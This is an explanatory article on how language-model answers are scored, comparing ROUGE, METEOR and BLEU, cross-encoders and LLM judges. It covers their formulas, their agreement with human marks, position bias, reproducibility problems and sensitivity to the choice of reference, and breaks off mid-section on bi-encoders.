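# Scoring language-model answers with ROUGE, METEOR and cross-encoders, and whether models can be trusted to grade themselves

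## What it means to score a model's answer, and how a scorer is tested

Scoring a language model's answer means assigning a number or a verdict to free text. Developers do this to compare models, or to stop a bad answer before it reaches a user. A program can score a multiple-choice answer just by checking which letter the model picked. Free text is harder to score because most questions have many good answers, and nobody can list them all in advance.

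A *scorer* is any procedure that produces such a score, and there are three main kinds. An *overlap metric* is a formula that counts the words or word sequences two texts share. The best-known are ROUGE and METEOR, both from the early 2000s, and BLEU, which comes from machine translation. A *cross-encoder* is a trained model, usually small, that processes two texts together in one pass and outputs a score for the pair. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade answers.

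### Why free text is hard to score

Suppose a teacher asks why people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon, and accepts this answer: "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth." The accepted answer is the *reference*, and each model-written answer to be scored is a *candidate*. Three candidates follow.

| Candidate | Correct? | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|
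| "Its rotation period and its orbital period are equal." | Yes | 1 of 16 |
| "The Moon turns twice on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth." | No | 15 of 16 |
| "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth, so the same half always faces us. Astronomers call this tidal locking, and many other moons in the solar system, including the large moons of Jupiter, behave the same way." | Yes | 16 of 16, in an answer of 46 words |

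A scorer that only counted reference words would score the false answer just below a perfect one and the short correct answer near zero. The word "twice" makes the second candidate wrong, but a plain count gives it no more weight than "the".

Everything in the long candidate is true, but it uses 46 words where 16 would do. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. The LLM-based scorer in *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) takes the aspect to be graded as part of its input. In one example, a model correctly describes a character's mission in a story, but the scorer gives the answer three out of five for conciseness because it opens with a needless phrase and then repeats itself in more detail.

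Two good answers may share little wording. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) built a set of 1,853 questions about 14 classic books, each with two reference answers written by different language models. They compared texts using ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that gives a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest word sequence two texts have in common. When both references had been graded "correct", they scored only 0.20 against each other. The answers of the system under test scored 0.16 against the references, so ROUGE-L barely distinguishes them from an independently written correct answer.

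Lighter rewording lowers scores less. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports a test on 33 correct answers, each paired with a reworded version that kept its meaning. Exact matching rejected every reworded answer. BLEU fell from 97.0 to 69.2 out of 100, but ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell only to 88.9, presumably because the rewordings kept most of the original vocabulary.

An overlap metric needs a reference. A cross-encoder can compare the candidate with a reference or, if suitably trained, with the question. An LLM judge can also work without a reference, but its verdict then depends on its own knowledge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20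 when the prompt included a reference solution. Today's judges are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, so these figures are out of date, but a reference still helps most on questions the judge might not be able to answer on its own.

### The formats of LLM judging

Zheng and colleagues also described the basic formats that LLM judging still uses. In *single-answer grading*, the judge gives one answer a mark. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added (ten models make 45 pairs, twenty make 190). Single marks can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model is changed.

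Pairwise judges also tend to favour the answer in a particular position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, applied this rule to five recent judges and found that the two orders gave consistent results in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

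Single-answer grading can also vary the order of the texts. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer in two prompts that order the texts differently. Each prompt yields a mark of 0, 2 or 4, and a program divides each mark by four and averages the two results. A candidate that gets a 4 and a 2 scores 0.75.

A third format is the *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge applies to the answer, often with a yes or no for each. For the Moon question, the criteria might be that the answer states that one rotation takes as long as one orbit, contains no false statements, and stays under 30 words. The short correct candidate meets all three, the false one fails the first two, and the long one fails only on length. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran judges with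 one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once, since people use rubrics both ways. They treat the first as primary because, when a judge sees the whole rubric, its verdict on one criterion may affect its verdict on the next.

### What "without an LLM judge" means

A cross-encoder is a pretrained language model, so the phrase "without an LLM judge" can be confusing. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) builds its answer scorer, SAS, on RoBERTa-large, a model of roughly 355 million parameters, with further training on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the reference answer is "40,000" and the candidate answer is "tens of thousands". The two answers share no words, so word overlap gives 0. SAS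 gives 0.55, and the human judgment was 0.50.

A cross-encoder outputs a number with no explanation. SentenceTransformers' *Cross-Encoders*, the documentation of a software library for these models, describes a value between 0 and 1 for each pair of texts. (The same page contrasts this with a *bi-encoder*, which turns each text into a vector separately so that a program can compare the vectors.) A cross-encoder has no sampling step, so the same pair of texts gets the same score every time, apart from rounding differences. "Without an LLM judge" therefore means without a *generative* judge, and the scorer can still be a machine-learning model.

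Generative judges are less consistent, though how much less depends on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that in repeated trials at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 7.9%. Among the newer judges Han and Kim tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict in all three rounds on every repeated comparison, while GPT-6 Luna did so on 81% of them.

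Consistency is useful in a scorer, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a marked position bias even though their agreement with themselves exceeded 0.95. A cross-encoder that misjudges a certain kind of answer will likewise misjudge it on every run.

Some scorers are hard to classify as either LLM judges or cross-encoders. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one of these, Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.8-27B. It reads an answer and a rubric and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. It is as large as an LLM judge, but its output resembles a cross-encoder's. Decider doesn't count as an LLM judge if the term is limited to scorers that generate text.

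### Testing a scorer against people

To test a scorer, researchers collect human marks for a set of answers, run the scorer on the same answers, and measure how well the two agree. The most common statistic is Pearson's correlation. With $x_i$ for the human mark on answer $i$, $y_i$ for the scorer's, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

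Pearson's correlation reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the marks have no linear relation. Two other statistics depend only on order. Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is based on every pair of answers and, if there are no ties, equals $(C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ is the number of pairs that people and the scorer put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite order.

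Correlation ignores a constant offset. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that a scorer that always marks too harshly can still have a high $r$, so it also reports the average size of the error and the agreement on who passes. Han and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a judge that always marks 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but only moderate agreement on the marks themselves. Some of this also appears in their real data, where 36 of 54 LLM judges reached a correlation of 0.80 but only 27 of those 36 also passed the test of agreement.

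For verdicts, such as pass and fail, the simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share that match the human verdict. For candidates with marks, a program can first turn the marks into preferences by checking which candidate in each pair has the higher mark. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this to put different formats on one scale.

Accuracy can flatter a useless scorer. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers and a scorer passes all 100. Its accuracy is 90%, and it has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

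$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. In the example, $p_o = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so $\kappa = 0$. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called moderate, and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

Norman and colleagues show that on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with expert votes, a judge can have about 85% raw agreement but a $\kappa$ of only about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of 0.70, so chance alone doesn't explain the drop. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that the person called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out.

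A scorer's agreement with people should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. In Han and colleagues' data, three experts annotated each of 1,994 answers, and their average $\kappa$ with one another was 0.80. A judge with a $\kappa$ of 0.78 on that task agrees with the experts about as well as another person would. On a task where people agree less, the same $\kappa$ could be higher than the agreement between people.

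### Single answers and whole systems

A scorer can agree with people about single answers, about the average quality of whole models, or about both. Suppose $m$ systems each answer $n$ questions. In the notation of *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), slightly adapted, *answer-level* and *system-level* agreement are

$$r_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{C}(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{C}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

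where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ hold the human marks and the scorer's marks for the $m$ answers to question $i$, $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ hold each system's average, and $\mathcal{C}$ is any correlation. The two can come apart completely. Here are made-up marks out of ten for systems A, B and C on four questions.

| Question | People (A, B, C) | Scorer (A, B, C) | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 6, 3 | 10, 5, 0 | 1.00 |
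| 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 8, 7, 2 | 6, 5, 7 | −0.33 |
| Average mark | 8, 6, 3 | 6.5, 5.5, 4 | 1.00 |

Within questions, the scorer gets six of twelve comparisons right, no better than chance, and its answer-level $\tau$ averages 0. Yet it ranks the systems perfectly. This four-question example was constructed to produce that result, but it can occur naturally over hundreds of questions because independent errors cancel in an average. Averaging over more questions does not remove a consistent bias for or against one system.

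Han and Kim found both outcomes in one experiment. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and ran the five judges on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed poorly with the single votes ($\kappa$ of 0.27 and 0.30), yet each ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a $\tau$ of 0.89, or two of 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna matched neither the votes nor the ranking well, with a $\kappa$ of 0.05 and a $\tau$ of 0.17. The $\kappa$ values are low partly because each human verdict is one user's vote, and because the sample excludes human ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

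The pattern is much older than LLM judges. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites translation results in which BLEU's correlation with human judgements is above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. Even the system-level figure can mislead when the systems differ a lot in quality, because such systems are easy to rank. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, kept only pairs of summarisation systems with the small score differences common in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements on these pairs was near 0.

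Someone choosing between two models mostly needs system-level agreement that holds when the models are close in quality. A good leaderboard correlation is no evidence of answer-level agreement, which is needed to block bad answers one at a time.

### How often researchers check

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers in natural-language generation (NLG) score text. They used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that covered the 30 most common text-generation tasks. They left out code and mathematics, where a program can often run the output or check the final answer.

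About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Older formulas are still common. BLEU was the most frequent automatic metric in the extracted data, followed by plain accuracy and then ROUGE. In a sample of 50 papers the team read by hand, both annotators found a stated purpose, such as fluency or relevance, for only 21% of the metrics.

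Most of the papers that used an LLM judge didn't check it against human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with a judge, 433 also had human evaluation, and 254 compared the two. That is 37.4% of the papers with a judge and just under 8% of all 3,334. In 2025 alone, 16% of all papers made the comparison. Of the papers that had both kinds of evaluation but didn't compare them, 76.3% had scored at least one criterion both ways, so many of the missing comparisons would have taken little extra work.

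The data don't quite support the conclusion that LLM judges are replacing human evaluation. After adjusting for year, task and venue, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. The counts are somewhat uncertain. The extraction agreed with human readers about whether a paper compared its LLM judge with human evaluation in 88.9% of a 90-paper sample, and some trained metrics that output only a score may have been counted as LLM judges. Where papers did report a comparison, agreement was moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was near 0.4 or lower.

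## The case for counting shared words: ROUGE and METEOR

An overlap metric is a short formula, and most of its advantages follow from that. Anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it and check it by hand. An ordinary computer can score thousands of answers at almost no cost, and the same texts with the same settings should always give the same number. The formula also has no information about who wrote the candidate, so it can't favour one developer's model as an LLM judge might. (It can still do so indirectly if a language model wrote the reference, because candidates that share that model's habits of wording will overlap with it more.)

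When these formulas appeared, the alternative was human marking. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) wrote in *BLEU* that human evaluations of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to see the effect of each day's changes. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even simple manual marking at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation of summarisation systems, would take over 3,000 hours.

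### BLEU and what its successors changed

BLEU counts matching *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. "Audience" is a 1-gram, "the audience" a 2-gram (or bigram), and "to the audience" a 3-gram. BLEU uses *precision*, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

A bad translation can easily get a high plain precision score by repeating a word from the reference. In one of Papineni and colleagues' examples, the candidate is the word "the" seven times over, and one of the references is "The cat is on the mat." Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, counting a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

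Very short candidates are another problem. The candidate "of the" can have perfect precision against a long reference. BLEU handles this with a *brevity penalty*, a factor that lowers the score when the candidate text is shorter than the reference text. The whole formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$, $c$ is the length of the candidate text and $r$ the length of the reference text. BLEU was meant for whole test sets, so all of these quantities are totals over many sentences.

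Papineni and colleagues left recall out because they wanted to use several references at once. If three translators write "always", "invariably" and "perpetually", a good candidate uses only one of them. A candidate that used all three would have higher recall but be a worse translation.

ROUGE and METEOR both brought back recall. ROUGE kept BLEU's n-grams and applied them to summaries, where much of the task is to cover what the reference covers. METEOR was still a translation metric, but it changed more of BLEU's method. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU's brevity penalty was a poor substitute for recall, and that a single sentence scores zero whenever any of the four n-gram precisions is zero. They replaced the longer n-grams with single-word matches and a separate penalty for word order, and they let a word match its inflected forms and synonyms.

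### How ROUGE works

ROUGE is a family of formulas. The basic one, ROUGE-N, is n-gram recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S}\sum_{g \in S} \text{match}(g)}{\sum_{S}\sum_{g \in S} \text{count}(g)}$$

Here $S$ runs over the references, $g$ runs over the n-grams of length $n$ in each reference, and $\text{match}(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in both texts. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. With one reference and $M$ matching n-grams, the recall, precision and F1 versions are

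$$R=\frac{M}{\text{n-grams in reference}},\qquad P=\frac{M}{\text{n-grams in candidate}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Lin's ROUGE-N measured only recall. That was reasonable at DUC, where each task set an approximate length and a system couldn't gain much by writing more. A language model's answers can be any length, and F1 is now the usual version.

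The choice matters a lot for long answers. The 46-word Moon answer from the previous section contains all 16 words of its reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1.00. Its precision is 16/46, or 0.35, and its F1 is 0.52.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference sentence of $m$ words and a candidate sentence of $n$ words, recall is $\text{LCS}/m$ and precision is $\text{LCS}/n$. In an example adapted from Lin, the reference "police killed the gunman" and the candidate "the gunman killed police" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.0. Their LCS is "the gunman", so ROUGE-L is 2/4, or 0.5.

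For longer texts, ROUGE-L takes the reference one sentence at a time, finds the LCS of that sentence with each candidate sentence, and pools the matched reference words. The software therefore has to split both texts into sentences, which affects repeatability.

Lin's package also includes two measures that are rarely used today. ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches, and ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

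### How METEOR works

METEOR starts by pairing words in the candidate with words in the reference. Each word can have at most one partner. By default there are three passes, and each pass considers only the words that the earlier ones left unpaired:

1. Pair words that are identical.
2. Pair words with the same stem, so that "computers" matches "computer".
3. Pair words that are synonyms according to WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning.

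Sometimes several pairings match the same number of words. METEOR then uses the one that best preserves word order. (If the two texts are written one above the other with lines between partners, this is the pairing with the fewest crossing lines.)

With $m$ matched words, precision $P$ is $m$ divided by the candidate's length, and recall $R$ is $m$ divided by the reference's length. METEOR combines them in a mean that leans heavily towards recall:

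$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

The last step is word order. METEOR groups the matched words into as few *chunks* as possible, where a chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Then

$$\text{penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{m}\right)^3, \qquad \text{score} = F_{\text{mean}}\,(1-\text{penalty})$$

An exact copy of a sentence is a single chunk, so its penalty is close to zero. If no two matched words are adjacent in both texts, each match is its own chunk and the penalty halves the score. "The gunman killed police" has four matches in three chunks, which gives a penalty of 0.21 and a score of 0.79. This is well above its ROUGE-L score, although the sentence reverses who killed whom.

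Because METEOR weights recall heavily, it also penalizes long answers less than F1 does. The long Moon answer has an F1 of 0.52 but a METEOR score of 0.84.

The constants in these formulas came from early experiments on a small amount of data, and METEOR's developers later changed them. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, rewrote the formulas with three adjustable parameters:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{PR}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \gamma\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{m}\right)^{\beta}$$

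The original version has $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Tuning against human marks for adequacy and fluency together gave 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28. On separate test data, this raised the correlation with those marks only from 0.570 to 0.578. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version that also matches multi-word paraphrases and gives content words more weight than words like "the". So "METEOR" refers to several formulas that give different scores for the same text.

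### Three candidates for one reference

Banerjee and Lavie illustrate chunks with the reference "the president then spoke to the audience" and the candidate "the president spoke to the audience". All six of the candidate's words match words in the reference, which has seven. ROUGE-1 precision is 6/6 and recall is 6/7, so F1 is 0.923. Four bigrams match, out of five in the candidate and six in the reference, so ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.727.

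For METEOR, $P=1$ and $R=6/7$, so $F_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.870. The missing "then" splits the matches into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is therefore $0.5\times(2/6)^3$, or 0.019, which reduces the score to 0.853. With the 2007 parameters, the score would be 0.782.

The table adds two more candidates. One contradicts the reference, and the other means roughly the same thing in different words.

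| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | METEOR | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the president spoke to the audience" | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.853 | 0.512 |
| "the president never spoke to the audience" | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 0.489 |
| "afterwards he addressed the crowd" | 0.167 | 0 | 0.074 | 0 |

ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 in all three rows because the matching words are always in the same order. The METEOR score in the last row is calculated on the assumption that no synonyms match.

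All four scores put the contradiction just below the nearly exact copy and far above the paraphrase. METEOR separates the first two candidates by only 0.012, less than ROUGE-1 does. The word "never" lowers precision, which METEOR gives little weight.

METEOR's synonym pass was meant to help with paraphrases, and it does when only one word differs from the reference. Without synonyms, "the president then talked to the audience" scores 0.841, the same as the candidate with "never". If the synonym list pairs "talked" with "spoke", all seven words match in one chunk and the score rises to 0.999.

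The pass raises the third candidate's score much less. If the list pairs "addressed" with "spoke", the score rises from 0.074 to 0.147. Even a generous list that also paired "afterwards" with "then" and "crowd" with "audience" would bring it only to 0.464, far below the false candidate's 0.841. No dictionary will list "he" as a synonym for "president", because the match depends on who the sentence is about.

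Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, the METEOR code in the Python library NLTK, weakens the synonym pass further. It keeps the original three parameters but looks for synonyms only after reducing words to their stems. "Audience" becomes "audienc", which isn't a word, so none of its synonyms can match. Stemming leaves "spoke" unchanged, but WordNet lists the verb as "speak", and the code requires the same spelling. The correct sentence with "talked" therefore still scores 0.841 in NLTK, the same as the false one.

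### The original tests against people

Lin tested ROUGE on three years of DUC data. The table gives the system-level Pearson correlations between human marks and ROUGE scores computed with one reference, without stemming or removing common words.

| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
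| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The correlations for summaries of single articles were high, and in 2002 close to perfect. For summaries of several articles they were much lower and depended heavily on settings. Ignoring common words such as "the" raised ROUGE-1's correlation on the 2001 multi-article task from 0.48 to 0.86. No variant of ROUGE was best on every task. ROUGE-2 did best on summaries of several articles, but on ten-word summaries it did much worse than the other two variants, presumably because such short texts share few bigrams.

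Lin suspected that small samples explained some of the low correlations. People had marked 149 or more summaries per system in the single-article tasks but only about 30 in most of the multi-article ones. The 2002 multi-article task had 59, and its correlations were higher than those for 2001 and 2003.

The human marks in this test also suited ROUGE, because they too were based on comparing each candidate with a reference. The DUC judges went through one human-written summary unit by unit and recorded how much of its content the candidate covered. A high correlation with these marks is good evidence that shared words track shared content, but little evidence that ROUGE can detect a false statement or an awkward sentence.

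BLEU's first test was smaller. Papineni and colleagues compared five sources of English translations from Chinese, and BLEU's correlation with human marks was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual judges. Much of the ranking was easy, because two of the sources were human translators who were far better than the three machines. Even the better human translator scored only 0.26 out of 1 against two references and 0.35 against four, so a BLEU score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same test with the same references.

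Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on 2003 data from TIDES, a US research programme in translation. The Chinese-to-English part had 920 sentences, seven systems and four references per sentence. Two people had marked each translation from one to five for adequacy and fluency. At the system level, METEOR's correlation with the average marks was 0.964 and BLEU's was 0.817. Single-word recall alone had a correlation of 0.941, so most of METEOR's advantage over BLEU came from recall.

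Seven systems are very few for this comparison. Taken alone, a correlation of 0.817 from seven points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.97, which includes METEOR's result.

Banerjee and Lavie also examined single translations, which BLEU wasn't designed to score. For each system, they correlated METEOR's sentence scores with human marks for the same sentences, then averaged across systems. The average correlation was 0.331 for Chinese and 0.347 for Arabic. The synonym pass added little. On the Arabic data, the correlation was 0.312 with exact matches only, 0.329 with stems added, and 0.347 with synonyms as well.

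### Why averages agree with people so much better

The fall from 0.964 to 0.331 on the same data is about what one should expect from averaging. Suppose the score for a sentence reflects its quality, as people mark it, plus an error that is independent from sentence to sentence. If the correlation is 0.331, quality explains $0.331^2$, or about 11%, of the variation in scores. For a single sentence, the error then has about eight times the variance of quality, and a standard deviation about 2.9 times as large.

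Averaging over 920 sentences shrinks the standard deviation of the error by a factor of $\sqrt{920}$, or about 30, to roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of quality between sentences. If two systems' average quality differs by half the standard deviation of quality, the scorer will almost always rank them correctly.

Errors in the human marks shrink in the same way. Two people often disagree about a single sentence, which limits how well any scorer can match them. When Banerjee and Lavie used marks that another group had adjusted for differences between judges, the sentence-level correlations rose to 0.365 for Chinese and 0.403 for Arabic, a clear improvement but still far below the system-level figure.

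Papineni and colleagues built BLEU on the idea that "quantity leads to quality". A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". The researchers made clear that such losses cancel when systems are compared over a large test set, provided that they affect every system about equally.

I think this condition is the weak point of the argument for overlap metrics, and it is easy to violate. If one system mostly copies phrases from the source and another rewrites freely, the second will consistently lose points, however good its answers are.

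Later versions of METEOR improved sentence-level agreement with human judges, but it was still not high. On English translations from a 2013 evaluation, Denkowski and Lavie report a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.214 for METEOR and 0.124 for BLEU. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.214 means that METEOR and the judges ordered about 61% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Whether the scores are repeatable in practice

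ROUGE scores are reproducible only if everyone calculates them the same way. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores and found that only 5% listed their settings. By a fairly lenient standard, 20% gave enough information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

The software was a further problem. Only 35% of the papers cited a ROUGE package, and 76% of those citations were to packages with scoring errors. Grusky found the errors by running 17 common packages on about 13,000 news summaries and comparing their scores with those of Lin's original program. All but one package had errors, which ranged from misscoring nearly every text to scoring each text correctly and then adding random noise to the average. Nobody knows what share of the papers that didn't name their software used faulty packages, but Grusky assumes that it is similar and estimates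 that over 2,000 papers are affected.

Grusky measured the effect of the settings by scoring one summariser, which copies the first three sentences of an article, in several ways. The changes below are in points out of 100, relative to the F1 score from the original program with its default settings.

| Change in how the score is computed | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +1.31 |
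| Remove common words | −2.21 | −0.99 |
| Treat each text as a single sentence | 0 | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +9.92 |
| *For comparison: average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone changes a ROUGE-1 score by more than three times the average gap between leading models, and Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use stemming. A model scored with stemming can therefore outscore an equal or better model scored without it.

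Grusky then raised the same three-sentence summariser's ROUGE-1 score from 40.34 to 73.89 by choosing a faulty package and favourable settings. The best real model in the comparison scored 47.78.

METEOR scores also depend on the software used. In *Meh-Tricks*, a student project at the University of Göttingen, the GitHub user cluebbers ran eight METEOR packages on the same set of summaries. NLTK's version gave 0.382, while most of the packages built on the original Java program gave about 0.22. The project is small, but it plausibly attributes the gap to NLTK implementing an early version of METEOR while the Java packages use a later one. A reader who saw 0.382 in one paper and 0.22 in another could easily mistake the gap for a large difference in quality.

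These are failures of practice, and researchers can easily fix them by agreeing on one package, setting its version and options, and publishing those details with the candidates and references. Anyone could then reproduce the score exactly, which is still hard to guarantee with an LLM judge that a company may change or withdraw.

### How much depends on the choice of reference

Even with the software fixed, scores can still vary with the choice of reference, since another equally good writer would have written a different one. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured how much this affects rankings. One of their datasets, SummEval, has 100 news articles with 11 human-written summaries each. They drew one reference at random for every article, ranked 20 summarisation systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. Then they calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between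 the resulting rankings.

If the choice of reference made no difference, $\tau$ would be 1. For ROUGE-1 the average was 0.51, which means that two draws put roughly a quarter of all pairs of systems in opposite orders. ROUGE-L did somewhat better at 0.62 and BLEU worse at 0.38. In some pairs of draws, the two ROUGE-1 rankings were unrelated.

METEOR was steadier, with an average of 0.76, and Casola and colleagues suggest it as an affordable compromise when there is only one reference. I'd be cautious about applying that advice to current models, because 16 of the 20 systems date from 2017 to 2019. When the researchers ranked only the four large language models among them, METEOR's average was 0.60 and ROUGE-1's was 0.58. These figures are rough, since four systems make only six pairs, but they give little sign that METEOR is better.

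The result also varies with the dataset. On short summaries from DUC 2004, again with four language models, ROUGE-1 rankings barely changed with the reference, and the average $\tau$ was 0.99. Casola and colleagues think the 75-character limit may be the reason, since it leaves writers little room to differ. The larger number of documents, 489 compared with 100, may also have helped.

Papineni and colleagues had found no such problem in 2002. They replaced four references with one, chosen at random for each news story, and the ranking of their five sources of translations stayed the same. But two of the five were human translators, and the scores were far enough apart that only a large change would have altered the ranking. Casola and colleagues had 20 systems, many with similar scores, which is closer to what people see when they consult a leaderboard.

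Like the paired answers about classic books, good summaries of the same article share little wording. When Casola and colleagues scored each human-written SummEval summary against the others for the same article, the average ROUGE-L was about 29 out of 100. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on which reference it is compared with.

Using more references helps ROUGE because it usually takes the best match, so a candidate is more likely to share wording with at least one of them. On SummEval, this version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. (BERTScore compares the vectors that a pretrained model assigns to the words, so it can give credit for different words with similar meanings.) Averaging over the references instead of taking the best match made ROUGE even more stable.

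Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per text. ROUGE takes almost no compute to run, but people may have to write five or more answers to every question to get a ranking that stays the same when the references change.

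## The case for a small trained scorer: cross-encoders

A trained scorer can often give credit for a good answer that is worded differently from the reference, even when there is only one reference. Developers start with a language model that already captures which words and phrases have similar meanings, then train it further to output a score. Most of these scorers have 100 to 400 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

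### Comparing vectors

Most trained scorers are built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on one of its successors. BERT is an *encoder*, a model that outputs a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each word of its input instead of generating text. Each layer updates every word's vector with a weighted mix of the other words' vectors, a step called *attention*. "Bank" therefore gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

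A bi-encoder typically averages the word vectors of a text into a single vector. It does this for the candidate and the reference separately, and a program then computes the cosine of the angle between the two results:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

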